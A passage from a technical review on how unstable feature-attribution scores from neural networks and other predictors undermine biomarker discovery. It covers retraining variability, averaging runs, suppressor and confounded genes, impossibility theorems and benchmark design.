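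*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) compared popular interpretation methods on many tabular datasets and found no association between the accuracy of predictions and the stability of their interpretations, so high accuracy does not guarantee a stable ranking. The interpretations were also less stable than the predictions.

### Ten training runs on influenza data

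Claborne and colleagues tested how retraining and redesigning a network changes its attribution scores, using data from cells infected with influenza. Their network has a separate subnetwork with two hidden layers for each kind of molecule. It fuses the subnetworks' outputs by averaging or concatenating them, then passes the result through a final hidden layer. They trained the network ten times per setting and scored the molecules with DeepSHAP.

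Across training runs, even the eight metabolites with the best average ranks moved between the top 1% and the middle of a list of 351 molecules. Other molecules usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally reached the top, so a researcher who trained the network only once could mistake one of them for a strong candidate. These runs used the smaller, easier dataset, with two classes, infected and control. In a later experiment on the same dataset, all the networks compared classified the held-out samples perfectly.

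The researchers then added columns of random noise to the 120 metabolites, leaving the proteins unchanged. They used up to 4,000 noise columns (the methods section also gives 40,000, but the layer sizes it lists are for 4,000). They used the weighted Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of the real molecules with and without the noise. As a reference, they compared two networks trained without noise columns from different seeds.

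Agreement fell steadily as the noise increased, but generally remained high. The best metabolites ranked lower relative to proteins, while the variation in rank among metabolites hardly changed. In a list that mixes proteins with metabolites, the number of uninformative columns in one data type can therefore affect how its molecules rank against those of the other.

Changing the layer sizes did not reliably keep the rankings stable. The researchers enlarged the metabolite subnetwork and shrank the protein subnetwork as noise increased. When the protein layers started with 128 units, this made the rankings much more stable, but the network's test performance fell, perhaps because the 21 units left in those layers at the highest noise level were too few to learn from the proteins. When the protein layers started with 512 units, the network with fixed layer sizes had the more stable rankings.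 Rankings also became less stable with added noise in a second, previously published network design.

### Do unstable lists swap genes from one pathway?

One defence of unstable gene lists is that the genes replacing each other are interchangeable members of the same pathway, so the biological interpretation stays the same. Claborne and colleagues tested this in two ways and got conflicting results.

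They first trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the top-scoring molecules from each network. The table gives the forest's average area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and fusion scheme | All molecules | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, averaging | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two classes, concatenation | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Four classes, averaging | 0.70 | 0.73 |
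| Four classes, concatenation | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The selected molecules retained most of the predictive information, even though the rankings varied. But 10% of the two-class dataset is about 250 molecules, and the researchers compared these subsets with the full set rather than with random subsets of the same size. If infection changes hundreds of molecules, a random 250 might predict almost as well. Subsets that predict equally well also don't necessarily reflect the same pathway, because an infection can alter several pathways at once.

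In the second test, the researchers mapped each run's ranking on the two-class dataset to the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and looked for functions over-represented among the high-scoring molecules. The runs tended to disagree on the top ten functions, which should have matched if the runs had only swapped genes within pathways. The researchers concluded that the instability extends to biological function.

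This is evidence against the defence, but it comes from one small dataset. Many Gene Ontology terms also overlap, so two top-ten lists with different terms can describe much the same process.

Bensmail found a similar problem in a larger cohort, after reconstructing a published workflow that predicts resistance to radiation from the expression of 22,835 genes in 915 tumour samples. Bensmail refitted the predictor on 20 resamples of the cohort, and its AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. On average, the 50 top-ranked genes from any two refits had about nine in common, a Jaccard index of 0.099. Ten of the 20 top-50 lists had no significantly enriched pathway or function, and the most common term appeared in only two. The usual enrichment analysis therefore did not show that the lists reflected the same biology, though they may still share some, because a list of 50 genes can miss a small pathway.

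When the lists were lengthened to 500 genes, the mean Jaccard index rose to 0.577 and one term appeared in all 20 refits, but the recurring terms were broad housekeeping functions. Genes on the averaged 500-gene list appeared in a mean of only 3.5 of the 20 refits, so the genes that most refits shared must have had low average scores. Many of these shared genes may have scored zero and entered the lists through ties.

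One result supports the defence. When Bensmail replaced the 1,000 genes in the tumour-versus-normal task with uncorrelated combinations of them, the differences between strongly and weakly penalised models largely disappeared. This suggests that correlated genes were substituting for one another, although the compression also discarded other information. Correlated genes don't always share a pathway, so researchers who rely on this defence need to check which pathways the genes in their own lists belong to.

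### Electrocardiograms and a very large training set

Instability also occurs in large cohorts. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used about 871,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

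Twelve attributors then scored each point of a recording. For the same recording and attributor, the maps from networks with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.52, so one map accounted for only about 27% of the variance in another. Depending on the attributor, the average correlation ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late network layer, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad.

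SmoothGrad's high value does not necessarily mean that its maps are more informative. Its maps remained partly correlated with the originals when the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, so some of its stability probably comes from the shape of the recording or the network's architecture. But SmoothGrad did identify points that mattered to the predictions. Altering the 30% of points it scored highest reduced the AUC to about 0.50, the largest fall for any attributor.

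Arends and colleagues note that, in principle, networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. But networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, and a faithful attributor should then give them different maps. Their explanation is that different starting weights lead to different but equally valid internal solutions. If so, the low correlation partly reflects real differences between the networks.

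The value of 0.52 does not apply directly to gene lists, because it measures agreement between maps of single recordings. Averaging the scores over a cohort would probably raise the agreement.

### Reports of stable scores

Some studies that report stable attributions tested changes to the input data rather than retraining. A 2026 preprint on 1,100 patients with various cancers added random noise to the data or removed features, and compared the SHAP results. The Jaccard index averaged 0.778, so the lists shared about 88% of their features, and the rank correlation was 0.858. These values show that the scores were robust to imperfect measurements, but not how much they would change with another seed or another set of training patients. The values also depend on the amount of noise, since a small enough disturbance leaves almost any list unchanged.

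In Bensmail's reconstruction, the same workflow looks very stable or very unstable depending on the test. The top-50 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.887 when one refitted predictor was explained on two separate groups of 40 patients, but 0.108 when two refitted predictors were explained on the same 40 patients.

Scores can also be stable under retraining. Bensmail trained 100 boosted-tree models per split on the tumour-versus-normal task, changing only the seed. Their SHAP scores had a mean cosine similarity of 0.984, where 1 means that two sets of scores are proportional. For a neural network on the same task, the mean was 0.857. In most splits, however, 2 to 7 of the 100 networks had scores pointing largely in the opposite direction from the others, with almost the same accuracy as the others.

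This task was easy, with an accuracy of about 98%, and the training patients stayed the same within each split. The result shows that seeds can matter little for some predictors, but it does not test whether their gene lists would stay similar if the training patients changed.

| Comparison | What changed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pan-cancer preprint | measurements | Jaccard 0.778 |
| Bensmail, radiation resistance | patients explained | Jaccard 0.887 |
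| Bensmail, radiation resistance | training sample | Jaccard 0.108 |
| Bensmail, tumour versus normal | penalty strength | Jaccard 0.505 |
| Bensmail, boosted trees | seed | cosine 0.984 |
| Arends and colleagues, ECGs | seed | correlation 0.52 |

The Jaccard values are only roughly comparable because the lists differ in length and origin. The cosine and the correlation are on different scales.

### Averaging over training runs

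Claborne and colleagues advise training the network several times, checking how much each molecule's score varies, and considering an average if it varies a lot. Averaging n independent runs divides the random error by the square root of n, as it does for an attributor's sampling noise, so ten runs reduce the error to about a third.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, show why this is worth doing. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene probes, the three highest-scoring genes changed with the train-test split, although all three predictors classified the test samples perfectly. Their method refits the predictor on random resamples of the data and gives each feature the score

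(1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, *m* is the median of its non-zero scores and *s* is the standard deviation of its scores. It favours features that score high in most runs and vary little.

They tested the method on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which only 10 carried a signal.

| Ranking | True features in top 12 | Rank of strongest true feature | Lowest rank of a true feature |
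|---|---|---|---|
| One SHAP run | 5 | 669 | 670 |
| 10 resampled runs | 8 | 2 | 317 |
| 1,000 resampled runs | 8 | 1 | 85 |

The strongest feature scored zero in the single run, and ten runs were enough to correct this. Using 1,000 runs improved the ranks of the weakest features but brought no more of them into the top 12.

The remaining errors show a limit of resampling. The feature with the weakest true signal ranked above two stronger ones in all three rankings, probably because of chance variation in the 600 simulated cases. Every resample draws on those same cases, so correcting such an error would require new patients. Averaging over seeds alone is even more limited, because every run uses exactly the same training data.

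Averaging also preserves any error that all the runs share. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard attributors can rank a gene above the transcription factor that regulates it, because the network uses the regulated gene directly. If this happens with every retrained network, the averaged scores will have the same error. Averaging over many random starts splits the weight evenly among identical genes, so a large group of them could drop off the list, as it can with conditional Shapley values.

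The result also depends on which predictors are averaged, and the average hides their disagreement. Bensmail simulated researchers who averaged signed scores over a range of penalty strengths and reported the top 50 genes. *HMGCS2* appeared in more than 80% of reports when the range centred on strong penalties, and in none when it centred on weak ones. The two sets of models differed in mean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

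An averaged list may not describe any trained predictor. In the radiation study, even the closest match among the 20 refits' own lists included only 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list, and no gene on the averaged list appeared in all 20. This is a serious problem if the list is meant to explain a particular predictor that doctors will use. It matters less if the aim is to find candidates for laboratory tests, since those tests do not depend on any one network.

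Researchers can also count how often each gene appears in the list of top features. In *OmicsTransformer*, Feng, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained 20 models and reported both the union and the strict intersection of their top features. As the number of runs grows, the union becomes more inclusive and the intersection stricter. If runs are independent, a gene with a 95% chance of making each list has only a 36% chance of making all 20, and a gene with a 5% chance has a 64% chance of making at least one.

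Intermediate thresholds can fail too. In Bensmail's radiation study, requiring a gene to appear in 70% of the refits left about four genes, and requiring 90% usually left none. Publishing how often each gene appears, along with its average score, would let a laboratory distinguish a gene that scores moderately in every run from one that scores very high in a few.

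## Why unstable scores undermine biomarker discovery

A laboratory pays for every candidate it tests, and it usually picks candidates from one ranked list. If another attributor or training run would have produced a different list, the laboratory spends some of its money on genes that ranked high by chance and never tests some real markers.

### What one list costs

Suppose 40 of 2,000 genes are true markers of a disease. A training run has a 50% chance of putting each true marker on its top-100 list, and it fills the other 80 or so places at random from the remaining 1,960 genes. A laboratory that tests the whole list finds about 20 true markers, pays to test about 80 genes that are not markers, and misses the other 20 or so true markers.

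A second training run gives a list of the same quality, but the two lists share only about 13 genes, of which 10 are true markers. Testing only the shared genes therefore raises the success rate from 20% to 75%, but misses half the true markers on the first list.

This works because the errors are random. Suppose instead that 30 of the 80 false candidates appear on every list, because something in the data or the attributor always favours them.

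| | All errors random | 30 errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | 13 | 41 |
| True markers among them | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate among shared genes | 75% | 24% |
| Kuncheva index | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The lists now look far more stable, yet three out of four shared genes are false.

After laboratory work, a team can try to replicate the findings in another cohort in two ways. It can measure the listed genes in new patients and test each one's association with the outcome, or it can repeat the whole discovery and compare the lists. Unstable ranking causes problems in the second case. Half the true markers on the first list are missing from the second, although a direct test might well have confirmed them. Someone comparing two published lists cannot tell whether a missing gene failed to replicate or ranked just below the cutoff.

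### How few candidates reach patients

Li and colleagues write that under 1% of published cancer biomarkers enter clinical practice, citing Kern's 2012 article, *Why your new cancer biomarker may never work*. Later reviews repeat the figure.

Savva, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *An original study assessing biomarker success rate in breast cancer recurrence*, screened 19,195 articles and found 2,437 markers linked to recurrence. Guideline bodies or regulators recommended 23 of them, or 0.94%. Successful markers took a median of six years to get a recommendation, and excluding markers first published from 2017 onwards raised the rate to 1.42%. The rate may be higher for proteins. *Evolving stratification and biomarker discovery in cancer research* reports 41 in clinical use out of 1,261 candidates, about 3%.

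The rate also depends on what counts as success. *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic* uses the breast cancer proteins uPA and PAI-1 as its example of a well-validated marker that adds too little to patient care. Savva and colleagues count the same pair among their 23 successes because two organizations recommend it.

Unstable attribution cannot explain most of these failures. The two percentages from Savva and colleagues imply that about two-thirds of the markers first appeared before 2017, when the papers on SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT came out. *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic* traces the largest group of failures to true discoveries with too little clinical value, a problem no attributor could have fixed. According to *Novel Biomarkers in Sinonasal Cancers*, Kern's reasons include poor assays, unsuitable statistics, normal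 variation between people and badly chosen study populations. *A scoping review of factors influencing the implementation of liquid biopsy* adds in-house assays and unstandardised sample handling.

About 77% of the markers that never reached the clinic had only one publication, while the successful ones had a median of 79. This is consistent with the idea that many candidates are accidents of a single analysis. But a lack of money or interest would produce the same pattern, and a recommended test naturally attracts more papers.

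### Repeating the discovery in other patients

Two well-known gene signatures for breast cancer, one of 70 genes and one of 76, share three genes. *Analyzing biomarker discovery* (Forouzandeh, Rutar and colleagues, 2022) uses this and similar cases to argue that a list of biomarkers should come with an estimate of its reproducibility, just as a classifier comes with an estimate of its accuracy. The paper's Reproducibility Score is the average Jaccard index between the markers a procedure finds in one dataset and those it would find in another of the same size from the same population. The two breast cancer signatures have a Jaccard index of 3/143, or 0.02.

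Researchers cannot draw unlimited new cohorts, so the study resamples the existing one to get an upper and a lower estimate of the score. Its experiments test genes one at a time, mainly with t-tests, and use no neural network or attributor, so small samples alone can make gene lists hard to reproduce. The study cites a worst-case analysis by Ein-Dor and colleagues, in which guaranteeing a 50% overlap between breast cancer gene lists requires at least several thousand patients per dataset. Attribution adds further variation.

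*Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies that trained graph neural networks on brain scans and reported potential biomarkers of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism, depression or schizophrenia. The mean reported accuracy was 75.7%. The features that attributors scored highest varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a small set of brain regions recurred.

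Most studies of a given disorder used the same source of data, so differences between patients are unlikely to fully explain why their findings disagree. The studies also differed in network design, scan preparation and attributor, and a review of published results cannot separate the effects of these differences. However, Chan and colleagues point to studies in which attributors disagreed when applied to the same predictor.

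### Choosing the list that looks right

An analyst can run six attributors on a trained network in an afternoon. If the first list contains no genes the analyst recognises, it looks like a mistake, so the analyst checks the code, changes the baseline, tries another attributor and stops when familiar genes appear. Each step is sensible and nobody means to mislead, but the analyst's expectations have helped to pick the result, because the search would have ended at once if the first list had looked familiar.

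Suppose that ten of the 2,000 genes are familiar. A random top-100 list has about a 9% chance of including at least two of them. With six independent random lists to choose from, the chance that at least one does so is 42%. Running each of the six attributors with two baselines and five seeds gives 60 lists, which raises the chance to over 99%. Real lists overlap, so the true increase is smaller.

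The choice can change the biological interpretation as well as the genes identified. This happened in the breast cancer network of Higgins and colleagues, where either of the two interpretations could have supported a plausible paper.

Selective reporting was a problem in prognostic marker research long before neural networks. *Structured reporting to improve transparency of analyses in prognostic marker studies* describes a meta-analysis of the protein TP53 in head and neck cancer, in which Kyzas and colleagues found that selective reporting was a major obstacle to pooling the evidence. An unreported attributor is harder to notice than an unreported patient group because it leaves no gap in the data.

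After producing a list of genes, researchers often support it by finding earlier papers on those genes. Chan and colleagues call this subjective and inconsistent, and Li and colleagues consider it prone to selection bias. For a heavily studied disease, a determined search will find a supporting paper for a great many genes. It would be useful to search equally hard for papers supporting a random list, but researchers seldom make this comparison. If they also chose genes partly because they knew them from the literature, they are counting the same literature twice.

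Pathway enrichment depends on the comparison set, so it is less objective than it looks. Say a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 human genes, and 60 of them are among the 2,000 most variable genes that the researchers kept. A random top-100 list then includes three pathway genes on average. Compared with the whole genome, where the expected number is 0.5, three genes would give a p-value of about 0.014, even though the enrichment comes entirely from the filtering.

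Correlation between genes also inflates enrichment. The usual tests treat genes as independent draws, but genes in the same pathway rise and fall together, so one chance association can put several of them on the list. The top functions also tended to differ between the training runs of Claborne and colleagues, so enrichment can support a different interpretation after each run.

### A stable score for an irrelevant gene

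Even if every run and every attributor gave the same list, the list could be wrong. Forouzandeh and colleagues give the extreme case of a procedure that declares every gene a biomarker and is therefore perfectly reproducible. They also describe a real dispute in which a large quality-control project on gene-expression technology found that ranking genes by fold change (the ratio of average expression in two groups) gave more reproducible lists than strict t-tests. But when Klebanov and colleagues later simulated data with known markers, the t-test recovered far more of them.

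Feature attribution has a more specific weakness. Suppose a disease process has strength D, which is what the predictor should estimate. Tumour samples also contain varying amounts N of normal tissue. D and N are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data cover three genes:

- gene A responds to both, so A = D + N
- gene B is active only in normal tissue, so B = N
- gene C responds to the disease but has noise of its own, with variance 3, so C = D + noise

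The best possible predictor is f = A − B, which equals D exactly. B has no association with the disease, but subtracting it removes the noise from A. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable. With normally distributed values and the mean as baseline, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values give these scores:

| Gene | Correlation with disease | Weight | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
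| A | 0.71 | 1 | 1.13 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The irrelevant gene ranks second, and C, a genuine marker, scores zero. More patients or more training runs would not help, because this is the single best predictor and every good run approaches it. The scores are also faithful to the network, because shuffling B raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, so the network does rely on B.

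Conditional Shapley values reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the predictor has only A and B as inputs, the mean absolute scores become 0.63 for A and 0.28 for B.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature salience* that an optimal predictor must use suppressors where they exist. The network is therefore correct to use gene B. The mistake is to infer from this that B indicates the disease, and the laboratory discovers it only when B, measured alone, turns out to be useless.

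Testing each listed gene's own association with the outcome would catch B, but would also discard genes that matter only in combination, so the test is better used to flag genes than to exclude them.

### Confounders

A confounded gene passes that test because a third variable, the confounder, influences both the gene and the outcome, so the two are associated even if neither affects the other.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients. In the first, 70% of patients die within five years, and slow handling of samples makes gene G read high in 90% of them. In the second, 30% die and G reads high in 10%. G is unrelated to survival within each hospital, but in the pooled data, 66% of patients with high G die, compared with 34% of those with low G. A network will use G, the attributor will correctly show that it does, and resampling the same cohort will reproduce this result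 every time, even though the association disappears in a third hospital.

Clark and colleagues built an image version of this by putting a watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs and training networks to tell the animals apart. The networks' AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both.

In cancer data the confounder may be the tumour's stage, and *Exploiting the noise* lists failure to adjust for stage among the reasons that markers don't reach the clinic. Differences between laboratories, known as batch effects, are another common source of confounding. Nativel and colleagues warn that correcting for them can remove real biological signal. They recommend making the correction within each training fold so that no information leaks from the test patients.

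### Prognostic and treatment-predictive markers

A gene can be a true marker of the wrong thing. A prognostic marker indicates how a patient will fare whatever the treatment, while a treatment-predictive marker indicates whether the treatment will help. Xiao, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis*, write the expected outcome as

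E[Y] = f_prog(x) + f_pred(x) × T

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Only f_pred matters for the choice of treatment.

Suppose the outcome in a randomised trial is 2P + Q × T for two genes P and Q, where T is 1 for the treated half of the patients and 0 for the rest. A predictor without T as an input learns the average, 2P + 0.5Q. If the genes vary equally, P scores four times as high as Q, yet P is irrelevant to the choice of treatment.

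In a worse case, Q lowers the outcome by 0.5 per unit in untreated patients and raises it by 0.5 in treated ones, so its average effect is zero. Any faithful attributor then gives Q a score of zero in every run, even though the treatment choice should depend on Q.

Xiao and colleagues instead train a network with separate outputs for treated and untreated patients, and attribute the difference between the two outputs. In tests with real images and simulated outcomes, this often identified the treatment-predictive feature better than an ordinary network did, especially when the prognostic effect was strong. The method needs patients from both groups, because data on treated patients alone cannot distinguish predictive markers from prognostic ones, however stable the ranking. Confusing the two can lead to ineffective or harmful treatment.

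### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, a score can fail to describe the predictor correctly. The examples so far depend on the assumption that it does.

Their main theorem covers attributors that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline's average prediction. Linear here means that if the predictor is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

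Two further assumptions are needed. First, the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside it. Second, the class of possible predictors is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

A user then wants to decide between two behaviours, for instance whether the predicted risk rises or falls as a gene's expression increases slightly. The user sees only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the chance of a correct decision when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity the chance when the second holds, each for the least favourable predictor. The theorem is that

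specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1.

An example with one gene shows why. The patient's expression is 1 and the baseline is 0. As expression increases from 0 to 1, the first predictor falls from 0 to −0.5 at the midpoint, then climbs back to 0. The second rises from 0 to 0.5 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. Completeness requires the gene's score to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for both predictors, even though near the patient's expression level, predicted risk rises steeply in the first and falls steeply in the second. The proof shows that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any score.

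This matters when researchers use a score to predict what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison. That conclusion doesn't follow in general, and a positive score doesn't imply that raising a gene's expression would raise the predicted risk.

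The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this badly. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying the direction of an effect and whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

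The theorem shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that SHAP will find biomarkers, but it does not prove that SHAP cannot find them. It concerns small changes around one patient, whereas a gene list ranks genes by their average scores over a cohort, and a gene can be a good marker without having any particular local effect in the network.

For questions about the predictor's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the predictor directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. If the output can change no faster than the input, their formula implies that five random evaluations are enough to detect, over 90% of the time, a feature for which a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%. For ten features changed jointly, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Testing genes one at a time is therefore practical, but testing combinations quickly becomes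 impossible.

### One good panel may be enough

A defender of attribution can reply that a clinical test needs only one working panel, even if a hundred others would have worked equally well. The 70-gene signature supports this. It shares almost no genes with the competing 76-gene signature, but it became the commercial test MammaPrint, which four of the six bodies counted by Savva and colleagues recommend.

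For such a test, instability in discovery no longer matters once the developers fix the panel and validate it as a whole in new patients. A suppressor such as gene B is useful in the panel because it improves prediction. A confounder still does harm, but validation at other hospitals exposes it.

The reply fails when the aim is to learn about the disease or find a drug target. A laboratory that blocks a gene needs that gene to affect the disease, and the panel's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

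### Stability as a sign of validity

Another reply is that stable scores have tended to be good. In the survival networks of Zuo and colleagues, DeepSHAP led in both stability and identifying prognostic genes. Li and colleagues tested 20 biomarker methods against clinically established markers, and four of them (MOGLAM, DeePathNet, DeepKEGG and DIABLO) were both accurate and stable.

In the same benchmark, stable methods were not always better at finding established markers. MOFA and MCIA, which find variation shared across kinds of measurement, were highly stable, but neither ranked an established marker in its top 10 in any of 150 experiments. Neither method uses the patients' outcomes, so both can return the same dominant patterns each time whether or not those patterns affect survival. TMO-Net was unstable but ranked an established marker in its top 10 in 39 of the 150 experiments. High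 stability is a much weaker reason to trust a single list than low stability is to distrust one.

### Consensus among attributors

Combining several attributors removes errors specific to one of them. If three attributors each listed 100 of 2,000 genes at random and independently, only 0.25 genes on average would appear on all three lists, so agreement would be strong evidence that the lists were not random and independent.

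Agreement between attributors is weak evidence when the methods are not independent. LRP-0 and gradient times input, for example, always agree on a ReLU network. All attributors applied to one predictor also inherit its suppressors and confounders, so they would all select gene B above.

Attributors can also share a bias of their own. Clark and colleagues applied five of them, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two forms of LRP, to their cat and dog networks. Some networks had been trained on images where the watermark indicated the animal, some on images where it was uninformative, and some on images without it. All five attributors highlighted the watermark in every case. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while its informativeness in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection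 filter, which does not use the network, gave similar maps.

These examples are images, which have edges that a table of genes lacks. But the watermark also scored much lower when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers, so the size of the input values matters. Similarly, highly expressed genes get an advantage from a zero baseline.

A better consensus also varies the predictor. Li and colleagues combined rankings from their best-performing methods, which differ in both network design and attributor, into panels of candidates with very small p-values. Those p-values compare the agreement between rankings with the agreement expected from random order, but the rankings are not independent, because any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their patients. The panels include established cancer genes, which the researchers take as support, but four of the five mutation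 panels also include *TTN*. This gene encodes titin, the largest known human protein, so it collects many mutations by chance. Its selection may reflect a tumour's total number of mutations, which could itself be prognostic, or an error that all the methods share. Because the panels come from a single archive, only data from patients elsewhere could show which explanation is right.

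## Why predictors and attributors should be tested in pairs

The attributor that finds the most biomarkers with one predictor may be a poor choice for another. To recommend a predictor or an attributor, researchers need to test several attributors with each of several predictors. Most benchmarks instead keep one of the two fixed, or compare complete published methods that differ in both.

### A two-by-two example

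Suppose researchers train two predictors, A and B, apply two attributors to each, and count the known markers on each top-100 list.

| | Attributor 1 | Attributor 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Predictor B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both attributors find an average of 4 markers. But attributor 1 finds twice as many as attributor 2 with predictor A, and fewer than half as many with predictor B.

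The interaction measures this dependence. Predictor A averages 0.5 markers above the overall average of 4, and attributor 1 matches the overall average. If the two effects added up, A with attributor 1 would find 4 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5 markers. It finds 6, so the interaction is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for B with attributor 2, and −1.5 for the other two pairs. The interaction accounts for 90% of the variance among the four counts, the predictor for 10% and the attributor for none.

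Three common designs would miss this:

- **One fixed predictor.** Zuo and colleagues, for example, compared six attributors on a single network design. Here, a study that used only predictor A would recommend attributor 1, and a study that used only B would recommend attributor 2.
- **One fixed attributor.** *GRAFT* (2026), a benchmark that predicts plant traits from gene expression, applies GradientSHAP to every trained model, partly because DeepSHAP was harder to implement. Here, predictor A wins by 6 to 2 with attributor 1 but loses by 3 to 5 with attributor 2.
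- **Complete published methods.** If one team publishes A with attributor 1 and another publishes B with attributor 2, the methods score 6 and 5. Both look good, but a user who swapped their attributors would get 3 and 2.

Many studies don't compare interpretability methods. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that mention interpretability, and found that 86% used only one method. Their manual check of 100 papers agreed with the extracted information 98% of the time.

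Predictors and attributors can interact without changing which attributor is best. Suppose predictor A finds 8 markers with attributor 1 and 4 with attributor 2, while predictor B finds 4 and 2. The interaction is 0.5, but attributor 1 is better with both predictors. Predictor B halves both counts, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark should therefore report both the size of the interaction and whether the order of the attributors changes between predictors.

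Such changes in order are likely, because the predictor affects how well an attributor's formula works. For example, ablating one gene at a time works better on a predictor that relies on a single gene from each pathway than on one that spreads its weight over many correlated genes.

### Twenty published methods, each with its own attributor

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the most relevant to biomarker discovery because it tests lists against markers that doctors already use. The reference markers have the strongest grade of clinical evidence, such as support from professional guidelines, approved therapies or well-powered trials. Each of the three survival tasks has 12 to 14 of these markers, the task for response to the drug temozolomide has two, and the task for response to cisplatin has one.

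The researchers ran each of 20 methods 150 times (five tasks × six combinations of data types × five cross-validation folds). The table covers the methods that use SHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients or feature ablation, and shows how many of their runs placed at least one reference marker in the top 10 or top 100.

| Attributor | Method | Predictor | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | DeepKEGG | transformer with pathways | 46 | 82 |
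| DeepLIFT | P-Net | sparse network with pathways | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | TMO-Net | autoencoder | 39 | 56 |
| Integrated Gradients | GENIUS | convolutional network | 24 | 41 |
| SHAP | DeePathNet | transformer with pathways | 44 | 83 |
| SHAP | GAUDI | tree ensemble | 36 | 52 |
| SHAP | Pathformer | transformer with pathways | 22 | 40 |
| SHAP | CustOmics | autoencoder | 16 | 34 |
| Feature ablation | MOGONET | graph network | 10 | 25 |
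| Feature ablation | MoAGL-SA | graph network | 2 | 4 |
| Feature ablation | MORE | hypergraph network | 1 | 9 |

A random ranking of about 20,000 genes would succeed in fewer than one of the 150 runs for the top 10 and in about six for the top 100. DeepKEGG and P-Net both use DeepLIFT and build known pathways into their networks, yet DeepKEGG is among the best methods and P-Net does no better than chance.

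Among the eight methods that use DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, the choice of attributor accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the top-10 counts. The other 95% is between methods that share an attributor. That 95% includes the interaction between predictor and attributor as well as the effect of the predictor, so attributors may matter more than the 5% suggests. It also includes differences in data processing, since some methods score genes directly, while for others the researchers had to combine the scores of several methylation sites or microRNAs into one gene score.

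The missing comparisons are easy to see when the four methods with DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients are laid out as a grid:

| Predictor | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepKEGG | 46 | not tested |
| P-Net | 0 | not tested |
| TMO-Net | not tested | 39 |
| GENIUS | not tested | 24 |

Integrated Gradients has the higher average, 31.5 against 23, but no predictor appears in both columns. If Integrated Gradients also found nothing in P-Net, the predictor would probably be at fault. If it instead found a marker in 30 runs, DeepLIFT would be a poor match for P-Net.

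Li and colleagues attribute P-Net's failure to its sparse connections, which limit communication between pathways. This is plausible because DeepKEGG, which succeeded, uses self-attention to let every pathway influence every other. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a bad match between P-Net and DeepLIFT. Fan and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT had poor faithfulness on some attention networks, even though it worked well with DeepKEGG. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but DeepLIFT's success with one attention network is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

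### Does multivariate attribution always beat ablation?

Li and colleagues conclude that multivariate attribution, which scores each feature in the context of the others, "consistently outperformed" ablating one feature at a time. They count SHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer (an attributor for graph networks) and several kinds of built-in feature weights as multivariate.

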